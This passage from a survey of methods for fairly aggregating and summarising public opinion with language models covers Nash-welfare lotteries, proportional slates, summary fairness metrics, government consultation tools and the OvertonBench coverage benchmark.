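$$(0.1+0.8p)^2\,(0.9-0.8p)$$

It is highest when $2(0.9-0.8p)=0.1+0.8p$, which gives $p=17/24$, or about 0.71. The total utility, $1.1+0.8p$, is highest at $p=1$, so a rule that maximises it always publishes A.

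| Rule | Chance of A | Expected utility, first two people | Expected utility, third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Nash welfare | 71% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Best for the least satisfied | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Nash lottery is in the ex-ante core, which means that no group would do better by taking its share of the probability and using it as it liked. "Ex ante" refers to the time before the draw. For a group $S$ out of $N$ people, the core rules out any alternative lottery $p'$ for which

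$$\frac{|S|}{|N|}\,U_i(p')\ \ge\ U_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

with at least one member strictly better off. The third person controls a third of the probability and could spend it all on B, for an expected utility of 0.9/3 = 0.3. This is less than the 0.33 they already have. The first two could secure 0.6 each, which is less than their 0.67. No other lottery would be better for one of the three without being worse for another, so nobody has grounds to break away. Under the highest-total rule, the third person has only 0.1 and would do better alone.

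A lottery that maximises Nash welfare is always in the core. To generate a statement from this lottery one token at a time, the program adds up the probabilities of the statements that continue with each possible next token, then divides by the total probability of all statements that match the text so far. For example, suppose the lottery picks statement A with probability 0.71 and statement B otherwise. If both begin with "The council should", the program always writes those words, then continues with A with probability 0.71.

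The program therefore has to know every finished statement, and its utility for everyone, before it can write the first token. With only two options per token, there are about a quadrillion possible statements of 50 tokens. Blair and Larson reduce this number by having the program choose blocks of several tokens at a time. The lottery is then fair only among the statements that remain, and Blair and Larson prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. For example, the restriction might remove a statement that two people both value at 0.9 and leave only a statement that they both value at 0.01. Publishing the remaining statement would then be in the core.

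The way utilities are calculated also works against compromise in longer texts. Suppose two people each have a favourite statement that is worth almost nothing to the other. There is also a compromise statement, but each of its tokens is 20% less probable to each person than the matching token of their favourite. After three tokens, the compromise is worth 51% of the favourite to each person, slightly more than the 50% they would get from a coin toss between the two favourites. After four tokens, it is worth only 41%. From the fourth token on, the Nash lottery therefore gives the compromise no chance and each favourite a 50% chance.

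Blair and Larson tested the lottery only in an artificial setting, with 81 possible statements and randomly generated preferences. As the theorem predicts, no group could do better by breaking away from it. The highest-total rule became much easier to challenge as preferences grew more polarised. The experiment used no people or actual text, so we don't know how such lotteries would work for a real group.

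### Searching for a single statement

When the group needs one statement, Blair and Larson search for the text that is best for the least satisfied person, but they have no guarantee for this case. They use two search methods. Beam search builds the statement step by step, keeping the four best partial statements. Finite lookahead tries every short continuation from a small set of likely tokens, adds the first token of the best one and repeats. Because it looks a few tokens ahead, it can choose a controversial opening that a later qualification makes acceptable.

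Their main experiment scored statements by perplexity for the worst-off person, where lower is better. Lookahead averaged 4.18, worse than beam search but better than the Habermas Machine.

An additional experiment on five questions, with statements written by the small Google model Gemma 2 9B, was much less favourable. Lower numbers are better in every column. For the last column, GPT-4.1 acted as judge and ranked the six methods on behalf of each group member. The column gives each method's worst rank from any member, averaged over all runs.

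| Method | Perplexity, scored by Gemma | Perplexity, scored by Llama | Worst place from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 complete drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 complete drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one that was best for the worst-off person beat both beam search and lookahead on every measure. This weakens the case for building fairness into the choice of each token. According to GPT-4.1, beam search was only slightly better than the Habermas Machine, and lookahead was worse. When a different model calculated the perplexity, both searches also did worse than the best of only five drafts, which suggests that part of their advantage was specific to the model used for scoring.

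A general statement can get a lower (better) perplexity than a more specific one. In a test with 41 residents of Bowling Green, the beam search statement scored 3.29 and the Habermas Machine's scored 14.08. The beam search statement calls for affordable housing, better public transport, mental-health resources, improved roads and a community that welcomes everyone. The Habermas Machine's statement has some of the same general language but also calls for traffic cameras, high-speed internet, arts education, protection for tenants and support for refugees. A resident who had asked for one of these specific things might well prefer the Habermas Machine's statement despite its worse score.

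### Modelled people and limited texts

All these theorems assume that preferences are known, but in practice a model predicts them. If the model misreads someone's opinion, the procedure counts that person in the wrong group and cannot detect the error. Fish and colleagues therefore suggest a policy of "trust, but verify" for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements revealed a violation. Real votes would then replace the predictions, at least for positions that someone had submitted. Fish and colleagues also warn that the system won't be ready for such decisions until it can resist participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers.

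The newest work relies even more on simulated people. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that consults simulated members of the public whenever a user asks a contested question. It has to choose about ten respondents from a pool of perhaps 1,000. Fish's and Boehmer's procedures require too many model calls to run while a user waits, and Boehmer and colleagues' took 31 to 65 minutes per slate.

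In the basic version of the faster method, each of the 1,000 people has one unit to contribute, and an answer needs 100 units to get one of the ten places. The program gradually lowers the rating that counts as approval, and an answer gets a place as soon as its supporters have 100 unused units between them. A group of 300 people with similar views can therefore claim three answers. In a second version, the program first predicts each person's position, so only the ten chosen people have to answer.

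Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the number of simulated people needed grows only with the logarithm of the population, so the pool can be far smaller than the population it represents. On political questions and requests for personal advice, their method met its fairness standard more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did. But they measured this against the simulated people, so the results don't show whether the answers proportionally represented real people's views. The guarantee also covers only the ten answers. The chatbot still has to combine them into one response, and at that stage the general model in *Modular Pluralism* left out about half of the community comments.

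Another limit is that balanced justified representation is guaranteed over all possible statements only if the model can find the best one for any group. A model that never generates "keep current access" can produce a slate without it, and a check that uses the model's own drafts won't detect the omission. Statements written by participants are a better test because they don't depend on what the model generates.

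A lottery has its own problem as a way to choose a public statement. In the example with A and B, the city would have a 29% chance of publishing the text that two of the three people reject, and readers would not see the other one. The third person had a fair chance before the draw, but that does little for whoever loses it. Blair and Larson suggest treating the output as material for further discussion instead of a binding decision. A lottery makes more sense for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times, because both statements would then appear in roughly the intended shares. A council that publishes only once could print both statements with their probabilities, but that would be a weighted slate, which needs no lottery.

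## Fair summaries of many people's opinions

A public body that has received thousands of letters usually wants to summarize them rather than use a slate or lottery to give people statements to endorse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, call a summary unfair if any group's share of it falls below a set fraction of that group's share of the source. They set this fraction, the tolerance, at 0.8, so a group that wrote half of the source needs at least 40% of the summary.

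This standard requires proportional shares. Zhang and colleagues also define an equal-shares standard, which gives every group the same space whatever its size. If 90% of the text in the letters supports car-free streets and 10% opposes them, a proportional summary gives opponents a tenth of the space and an equal one gives them half. Like equal weights for communities, equal shares can misstate how opinion divides. Zhang and colleagues used proportional shares in their experiments because they expect a summary to keep the balance of its source.

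### Tracing words to groups

Counting the words a group's members wrote gives the group's share of the source. Its share of the summary is harder to measure because a summary rewords what people said. Zhang and colleagues tried two approaches. The first matches single words and counts each word in the summary for every group that used it, so if supporters and opponents of car-free streets both wrote "safety", the word counts for both. The second uses existing metrics based on language models (BERTScore and BARTScore) to score how closely the summary matches everything each group wrote. A formula then converts the groups' scores into shares that add up to 1.

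With $p_x(v_k)$ as group $v_k$'s share of the source, $p_y(v_k)$ as its share of the summary, $\tau$ as the tolerance and $r$ as the number of groups, the two main measures are the Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) and the Unfair Error Rate (UER):

$$\mathrm{BUR}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p_y(v_k)<\tau\,p_x(v_k)\text{ for any group}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \mathrm{UER}=\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}\max\big(0,\;p_x(v_k)-p_y(v_k)\big)$$

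Suppose supporters and opponents each wrote half of the letters, and the summary gives supporters 70% and opponents 30%. Opponents needed at least 0.8 × 50% = 40%, so the summary is unfair and its BUR is 1. Its UER is ½(0 + 0.2) = 0.1. Averaged over many summaries, the BUR is the percentage that are unfair, and the UER measures how far groups fall short.

This standard gives small groups little protection, since a group that wrote 5% of the source needs only 4% of the summary. Word matching also can't distinguish support for a group's position from rejection of it, because "close the streets" and "do not close the streets" share most of their words.

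### The 2023 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on six collections of texts. The table shows the results for GPT-4, averaged over the three ways of tracing text to groups.

| Source | Groups | Unfair summaries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about an allergy drug | Men, women | 66.4% | 9.9% |
| Tweets about the 2016 US election | Pro-Republican, pro-Democratic, neutral | 79.9% | 7.0% |
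| Yelp reviews | Positive, neutral, negative | 39.4% | 3.7% |
| Amazon reviews | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 74.8% | 5.5% |
| US Supreme Court arguments | 3 to 10 speakers | 96.8% | 4.6% |
| Public debates | 2 to 10 speakers | 87.7% | 6.9% |

For Amazon, the failure rate is 74.27% in the paper's introduction and 74.78% in its results, or about three in four summaries. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

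The percentages also depend heavily on the number of groups. A summary of an argument between ten people fails if any one of them gets less than 80% of their share, so a failure rate near 100% is unsurprising. The Supreme Court summaries failed most often but had one of the lowest error rates, because each speaker's share was small. The percentages depend just as heavily on the method of tracing text. Zhang and colleagues found 21% of one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Yelp summaries unfair using word matching, 36% using BERTScore and 64% using BARTScore.

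Human-written summaries weren't fairer than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. By word matching, 95% of the human summaries for Amazon and 68% of those for Yelp were unfair, compared with 68% and 21% of the model's. By BARTScore, there was almost no difference between people and the model on Amazon. The human writers were probably trying to be useful rather than to represent eight reviewers' opinions in proportion, so this is weak evidence about how fair people can be when they try.

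Adding the definition of fairness to the prompt had a small effect. On the drug tweets, the share of unfair summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 51.11% to 47.48%. It fell by about 6 percentage points on the election tweets and hardly at all on Yelp. But the shortfalls on the drug tweets became less evenly divided between men and women.

### Measuring coverage instead of space

Proportional shares work badly when many people make the same point. Suppose a council receives ten letters about car-free streets. Six support them, all because they would be safer. The other four each object for a different reason: deliveries, trade, disabled access and longer bus journeys. A sensible summary might have five sentences, one on safety and one on each objection. Supporters wrote 60% of the letters but get only 20% of the sentences, so this summary is unfair by the proportional standard. To match the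 letters exactly, it would have to make the safety point six times.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, therefore measure how much of the summary each document supports. They split the summary into simple facts, remove near-duplicates and use an inference model to estimate the probability that each document implies each fact. A document's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all the facts. With $K$ groups, average coverage $\bar p_k$ within group $k$ and average coverage $\bar p$ over all documents, the score for one summary is

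$$\text{Equal Coverage}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,\bar p-\bar p_k\,\right|$$

A lower score means a fairer summary. In the example, every letter implies exactly one of the five sentences, so each has a coverage of 0.2 and the score is a perfect 0. But a reader who sees one benefit and four objections could easily think that most people objected, unless the summary adds a word such as "most".

Li and colleagues compared the two measures with people's judgments of 25 product review summaries on which the measures disagreed. People agreed with Equal Coverage on 17 summaries and with proportional shares on 8. This supports Equal Coverage for short reviews that are clearly positive or negative, which are far easier to judge than letters about policy.

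Equal Coverage also has a serious weakness, because it gives a perfect score to a summary that no document supports. Every group's coverage is then zero, and so equal. The results suggest a milder form of this problem. Li and colleagues tested 13 models on five collections of reviews, tweets and news. For comparison, they also built summaries from randomly picked sentences, and these scored as well as or better than all 13 models on every collection. A random sentence often makes a point found in only one document, so coverage is low for every group and differs little between groups. The measure therefore needs a separate check that the summary is accurate and useful.

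A system can also be unfair in a way that no single summary reveals. A model whose summaries all favour supporters could have the same average Equal Coverage score as one that favours supporters in half its summaries and opponents in the other half, even though only the first puts opponents at a disadvantage overall. A second measure, Coverage Parity, detects this by averaging each group's surplus or shortfall over the whole collection before taking the absolute value.

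By this measure, all 13 models gave too much coverage to negative product reviews. They also favoured left-leaning tweets but mostly favoured right-leaning news articles, so none of them was simply biased to the left or right when summarising. Most models also favoured the majority opinion in product reviews. Llama 2 70B, for example, gave negative reviews too much coverage when most of the input was negative and too little when most of it was positive.

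### Training models to write fairer summaries

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, used these two measures to train models. Their method, FairPO, builds on direct preference optimisation, the technique ComPO used to learn from forum votes:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, and Equal Coverage identifies the most overrepresented and the most underrepresented group.
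2. The model writes two more summaries, one after the program has removed a few documents from the first of these groups, and one after it has removed a few from the second. The removed documents make up 10% of the set.
3. The fairest of the three summaries becomes the preferred text, and the least fair becomes the rejected one.
4. During training, pairs count for more if they would correct an imbalance across the whole collection.

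Removing documents produces summaries that differ in whom they favour, which three ordinary attempts at the same summary might not. For the last step, the program keeps running estimates of how much the model over- and underrepresents each group $k$, called $O(k)$ and $U(k)$. The weight of a preferred summary is the average, over all groups, of

$$w_k=\frac{2}{1+\big(O(k)/U(k)\big)^{C_k/\tau}}$$

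where $C_k$ is positive if the summary gives the group more than average coverage, and $\tau$ is now a setting that controls how strongly the weights vary. Suppose the model underrepresents opponents twice as strongly as it overrepresents them, so $O/U=0.5$. A summary that favours opponents, with $C_k/\tau=1$, gets a weight of 2/1.5 = 1.33 for that group. One that neglects them to the same degree gets 2/3 = 0.67.

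The researchers trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to write 50-word summaries of reviews and tweets. The table shows the average scores; lower scores mean fairer summaries.

| Model and measure | Untrained | Fairness prompt | Ordinary preference training | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Equal Coverage | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1, Coverage Parity | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
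| Mistral, Equal Coverage | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Mistral, Coverage Parity | 1.57 | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2, Equal Coverage | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.46 | 4.15 |
| Gemma 2, Coverage Parity | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced the imbalance across whole collections by about 62 to 73%, but reduced the unfairness of individual summaries by only 12 to 21%. It was therefore much better at stopping the model from favouring the same group every time than at making any one summary fair. That might satisfy a shopping site that publishes millions of summaries, but it is much less useful to a council that publishes a single summary of a consultation.

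People also judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs, and the summary from ordinary preference training fairer in 9. Both methods used Equal Coverage to pick training examples, so the comparison measures only the effect of FairPO's extra steps.

The fairness prompt gave the model the distribution of opinions in the documents and asked it to match that distribution. This improved the fairness scores, but a model judge rated the summaries worse. The judge found the ordinary summaries more relevant by a margin of 51 percentage points for Gemma 2 and 6 for Mistral. FairPO didn't make the summaries worse, but it needs training documents with group labels, and the researchers trained and tested it on one kind of document at a time.

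Somebody who summarises real letters often doesn't know how many of them support each view. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, looked for prompts that don't need this information. They tested whether framing the task in terms of frequencies, such as "3 out of 10 letters", helps language models summarise opinions fairly. The idea came from research showing that people make fewer statistical errors with frequencies than with abstract probabilities.

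### Do readers notice unfairness?

These measures define fairness from the writers' point of view. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) examines whether readers see it the same way. Six annotators read 50 tweets about the 2016 US election and 50 about the #MeToo movement, and listed every distinct opinion. They then judged 15-tweet summaries that the researchers had skewed by known amounts. The annotators didn't know who had written the tweets.

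For the election, most annotators called the summaries with many more tweets from one political side very unfair, and the balanced ones very fair. For #MeToo, the researchers varied the balance of tweets by women and men, from 15 by women and none by men to one by a woman and 14 by men. The annotators' judgments had no relation to this balance. They mostly gave the representation of opinions as their reason, and seemingly couldn't infer a writer's gender from the text.

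A summary can therefore leave out almost all the women who tweeted without looking unfair. Whether it is unfair depends on what the women said. If men made the same points, the summary covers every viewpoint but may misstate who holds it. If they didn't, the summary omits some viewpoints, and a reader who hasn't seen the original tweets can't tell. The annotators had read all 50 tweets first, so ordinary readers would probably miss even more.

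Shandilya and colleagues then had the same annotators rate how well each summary represented each opinion. They measured the inequality of these ratings with the Gini coefficient, a statistic economists use for income inequality. The more unequal the ratings, the more annotators called the summary very unfair, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.94. ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with human-written ones, had lower correlations with perceived fairness, at 0.51 to 0.64. A summary with 12 pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones got about the same ROUGE score as one with six of each. The correlations for the Gini coefficient are probably inflated, because the same six people, all aged 18 to 30, supplied both sets of judgments. But the study is still a good reason to measure the opinions in a summary as well as the groups behind them.

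### Judging a summary against one's own opinion

DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, was built so that people could judge summaries from their own point of view. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the United States to write opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Some questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and others were open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

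Another 4,500 people, six per summary, wrote their own opinion on the question. They then rated how well the summary represented their perspective, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The models hadn't summarised these raters' opinions, so the ratings measure how well a summary represents people like the contributors, not whether it is faithful to a particular contribution.

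To score many more summaries, the researchers trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these sets of judgments. Given a question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts the person's four ratings. On the remaining judgments, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings. The next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without special training, reached about 0.20. DeliberationJudge also took about 0.03 seconds per prediction, while most of the large models took more than 8 seconds.

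DeliberationJudge's lead over general models is smaller on representation, the rating that matters most here. Its predictions of how well people felt represented had a correlation of 0.47 with their ratings, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 with five examples in the prompt. DeliberationJudge also did much worse on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, where its correlation fell to 0.20 for representation and 0.05 for informativeness. A council that wanted to use a trained judge like this for a local issue would first have to collect ratings on that issue.

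The judge probably also can't rank models reliably on representation. Its ranking of the five models that wrote the 750 summaries had a correlation of 0.6 with people's ranking, and a random ordering of five models would do at least that well about one time in six.

DeliberationJudge then scored 18 models. Overall scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. One step on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the best and worst models were only a little over half a step apart.

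Scores rose as the models received more opinions, but stopped improving at about 100. The researchers interpret this as the models failing to use larger inputs. It could also mean that the first 100 people had already expressed most of the common views on a question, so the next 200 mostly repeated them. Views held by only one person in 200 might still be new, but they would barely affect an average over all participants.

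The paper is inconsistent about whether the order of the opinions matters. Its introduction lists order bias among the problems it identifies, but its results show no meaningful effect, at least for the two models that summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. These models represented people near the start of a list about as well as those near the end.

### Two kinds of minority

To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether President Trump's tariffs would be good for the economy and society, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

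First, they looked at people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries of opinions on tariffs represented these people less well than others by up to 0.08, or about two-thirds of a step on the five-point scale. On AI, the gap was about 0.02.

Second, they looked for unusual opinions. They converted each opinion into an embedding and calculated its local outlier factor:

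$$\mathrm{LOF}(x)=\text{average of }\frac{\text{density around } y}{\text{density around } x}\ \text{ over the 20 nearest neighbours } y \text{ of } x$$

A value above 1 means that an opinion lies in a sparser area than its neighbours do. On tariffs, the researchers calculated this value separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects and neither, then picked the most isolated 10% of each group. On AI, they did the same within each of eight topics. These unusual opinions scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Random groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the gap. The same pattern appeared in all 18 models and across the ten original questions.

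Part of this second gap may come from the judge. DeliberationJudge was trained on few unusual opinions, so it may underestimate how well people who hold them would feel represented. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because random groups contain mostly ordinary opinions. Checking it would require ratings from the people who hold the unusual opinions.

The people who considered themselves a minority and the people with unusual opinions were mostly different people. Of those in at least one group, only 9.0% were in both on tariffs, and 9.6% on AI. The published figures for tariffs imply that roughly 110 people considered themselves a minority and that about 18 of them were among the 108 with unusual opinions. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 12.

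The two methods differ because one records whether people feel in the minority, while the other compares their text with everyone else's. Participants hadn't seen the other answers, so they could only guess whether theirs was rare. One person who felt in the minority wrote that more data was needed to know what the tariffs would do, which many others also thought. Two people who didn't feel in the minority gave very unusual answers. One wrote that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and the other described using AI to help ferment kombucha.

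With both methods, the researchers looked for outliers within each side, not for people on the less popular side, who are the minority in the ordinary political sense. Someone who holds an unpopular position for its usual reasons therefore wouldn't count as a minority. That person might not feel in the minority either, especially if their friends agree with them.

Any rule that protects "the minority" therefore has to specify which minority. Guaranteeing space to people who feel outnumbered would do little for those with unusual arguments, and guaranteeing space to unusual arguments would let in some irrelevant ones. The guarantees from social choice theory protect neither, since they apply only to groups that are large enough and would all support the same statement, and people with unusual opinions usually have nobody to form a group with. Proportional shares are a reasonable rule for the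 less popular side of a question. Unusual arguments need a different rule, such as a separate list of points that few people made, with someone to decide which are relevant.

### Public consultations in Britain

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to analyse the responses. Language models first propose a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and the models then assign themes to every response. According to the tool's registration page, *Consult* (2026), demand exceeds capacity, and the government plans a full rollout in 2027.

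The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports how well the tool Consult assigned themes to responses in a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. In that consultation, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The main measure of agreement is the F1 score, which is 1 when two lists of themes are identical and falls with every theme that only one list contains. If Consult assigns two themes and a reviewer adds a third, the score is 0.8. The average score was 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers of the same response.

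According to the evaluation, Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own decisions. Each reviewer's list differed from Consult's only by that reviewer's changes, whereas two reviewers' lists differed from each other by the changes both had made. Consult would therefore tend to score better than the reviewers even if its themes were no better than a person's.

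Another British tool scored higher when people started from its output than when they worked separately from it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.93 when people edited the tool's assignments, but 0.75 when the tool and people worked separately. The tool found 90% of the final themes when officials started from its list, but about 75% of the themes that people had found on their own. The two tests used different questions, so part of the difference may have other causes. Still, the lower figures are the better guide to how much the tool misses without human help.

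Neither evaluation found that accuracy differed between the demographic groups it examined. The Consult evaluation compared people with and without a disability or health condition, an important comparison in a consultation about disability benefits. But a system can be equally accurate for disabled people on average and still miss an unusual point that one of them made.

There is less evidence on rare views. Consult's evaluators checked whether errors changed the ranking of themes and found that themes moved by half a place on average, but they left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses, roughly 3,200 in the main phase, as making a point that no theme covered. The evaluators reasonably take this as reassurance that no common theme is missing, but those responses are the first place to look for minority viewpoints. Reviewers added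 themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so Consult usually erred by leaving something out.

The traditional process can also miss rare views. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends that analysts build their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. A random sample of 200 has about a two-in-three chance of missing a point that one person in 500 makes. The department's tool processes every response and lists rare themes separately as "golden insights". This is a good way to protect unusual arguments if officials read the list. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that most members of the public considered human oversight of Consult crucial, and that they wanted more of it on sensitive and local issues so that the tool wouldn't miss critical information.

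### One set of comments, several sets of themes

The choice of model can also determine which arguments officials see. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four were 93 to 96% accurate on average at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when asked for each comment's main argument, Mistral Medium produced 137 different themes on average and GPT-5.4 produced 237.

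On average, two different models' lists shared only 3% of their themes. Two lists that one model wrote from differently worded instructions shared 13%. These percentages understate the overlap, because "food access" and "access to food" count as different themes. Even so, a test of whether the models could identify which side people were on would have rated all four models nearly equal and missed the large differences in how finely they divided the arguments.

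Giving the models 17 categories written by nutrition experts removed the deepest disagreements. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppress these disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes two arguments still has to go in one category. In a smaller test with 40 comments, a human annotator could revise their own labels after seeing the models' labels. The revisions often introduced an interpretation that none of the models had proposed, so a person still needs to read the comments even when several models are used.

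Sorting comments into themes loses details that officials might use. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, found that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt a commenter's wording 11 to 26% of the time. A count of how many people mentioned "costs" would lose that wording. In the same study, models asked to write their own comments mostly repeated the claims of government and industry, and rarely those of unions, advocates or individuals. Writing comments is a different task from summarising them, but this result is a good reason to check whether summaries neglect the same groups.

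One remedy is to link each point in a summary to its source. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises what residents say at city council meetings and cites the video of each comment. Residents can then check what someone said, which is useful because the software that transcribes the meetings can make mistakes. Earlier research found that such software makes substantially more of them for Black speakers than for White speakers. But the links can't correct for who attends. Longtime residents and homeowners speak disproportionately often at council meetings, so even a perfectly proportional summary would overrepresent them.

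## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

Researchers can check a summary against the comments it is based on. When a chatbot answers a contested question, there is no such source, so they first have to find out which viewpoints people hold. Wu and Bodhwani then recommend two measures. If $H$ is the set of viewpoints that people in the reference population hold, and $M$ is the set of viewpoints in the model's answer, then

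$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{Validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose a city's residents hold three positions on car-free streets. One chatbot lists all three, along with nine that nobody in the city holds. Its coverage is 3/3 = 1, but its validity is 3/12 = 0.25. A second chatbot lists two of the residents' positions and no others, so its coverage is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and its validity is 1. The first answer scores higher on coverage, even though three-quarters of its positions would mislead a council about what residents think. Adding a viewpoint can never lower coverage, so a test that measures only coverage favours long lists.

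A model could raise its validity score by stating one popular position in five wordings, so testers have to merge paraphrases before counting positions.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark, OvertonBench, from the opinions and ratings of 1,208 people in the United States, whereas the tests of community models took their lists of values from GPT-4. The participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 are about political subjects, such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 are about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" and "Are 'soulmates' real?"

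Each participant received three questions. For each one, they

1. wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters;
2. read answers from eight models and rated how far each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully");
3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten opinions from other participants.

The votes define the viewpoints, and an answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it rate the answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all the questions. The score doesn't include validity, so adding positions that nobody holds doesn't directly lower it.

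The researchers left out questions that depend on recalling facts, but people can disagree about facts too. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from the database Wikidata, and none reliably acknowledged the disputes.

### Finding viewpoints from votes

The researchers grouped participants by viewpoint using a method adapted from Pol.is, the platform that maps where participants disagree. The program codes each vote as 1 for agree, 0 for neutral and −1 for disagree, then treats each person's votes as the coordinates of a point. Suppose three residents vote on three statements about car-free streets. The first votes (1, −1, 1), the second (1, −1, 0) and the third (−1, 1, −1). The first two points are 1 unit apart and the first and third are about 3.5 units apart, so the program would group the first two residents together.

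Nobody votes on every statement, so the program compares two people only on the statements that both have seen. It then scales up the votes of people who cast few, multiplying person $i$'s votes by $\sqrt{d/d_i}$, where $d$ is the number of statements and $d_i$ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 10 of 40 statements gets a factor of 2. Without this adjustment, people with few votes would all appear near the centre.

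To choose the number of groups, the program splits off people who are far from every group's centre, merges groups that are very similar, and repeats this with many different settings. It keeps the version with the highest silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the next nearest one. The maximum score is 1, and the average over the 60 questions was 0.38, so the groups were distinct but overlapped.

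The main advantage of this method is that it groups opinions by people's own votes. A language model might group "regulate carbon strictly" with "regulate carbon, but protect jobs" because the wording is similar, even if their supporters reject each other's statements. In OvertonBench, participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. This difference is weaker evidence for the grouping than it looks, because the program formed the groups from the same votes.

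Language models also influenced the groups somewhat. For the 45 non-political questions, a GPT model wrote eight opening statements so that the first participants had something to vote on.

### Two ways to score the same answer

One of the political questions asks whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes revealed six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers two of them: that gun laws should be stricter, which about 61% of participants thought, and a mixed position that about 5% held. The ordinary score counts every viewpoint equally:

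$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{2}{6}\approx 0.33$$

The weighted score counts each viewpoint by the share of participants $p_y$ who hold it:

$$\text{Weighted coverage}=\sum_{y\in H}p_y\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ is covered}]=0.61+0.05=0.66$$

These are also the real scores of OpenAI's o4-mini on this question. None of the other seven models covered any of the six viewpoints.

The two scores can rank models differently. On carbon emissions, o4-mini covered only the view of the largest group, 49 people who wanted strict rules, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick covered only the view of three people who wanted regulation balanced against economic growth. Both models had an ordinary score of 0.25 because each covered one of four viewpoints, but their weighted scores were 0.80 and 0.05 respectively. As with the weights for communities, which score is better depends on what a council wants to learn.

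### Results for eight models

The table shows the scores after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. The last two columns are unweighted.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | 15 political | 45 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
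| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |
| *One viewpoint per question* | 0.169 | – | – | – |
| *Largest viewpoint only* | – | 0.524 | – | – |
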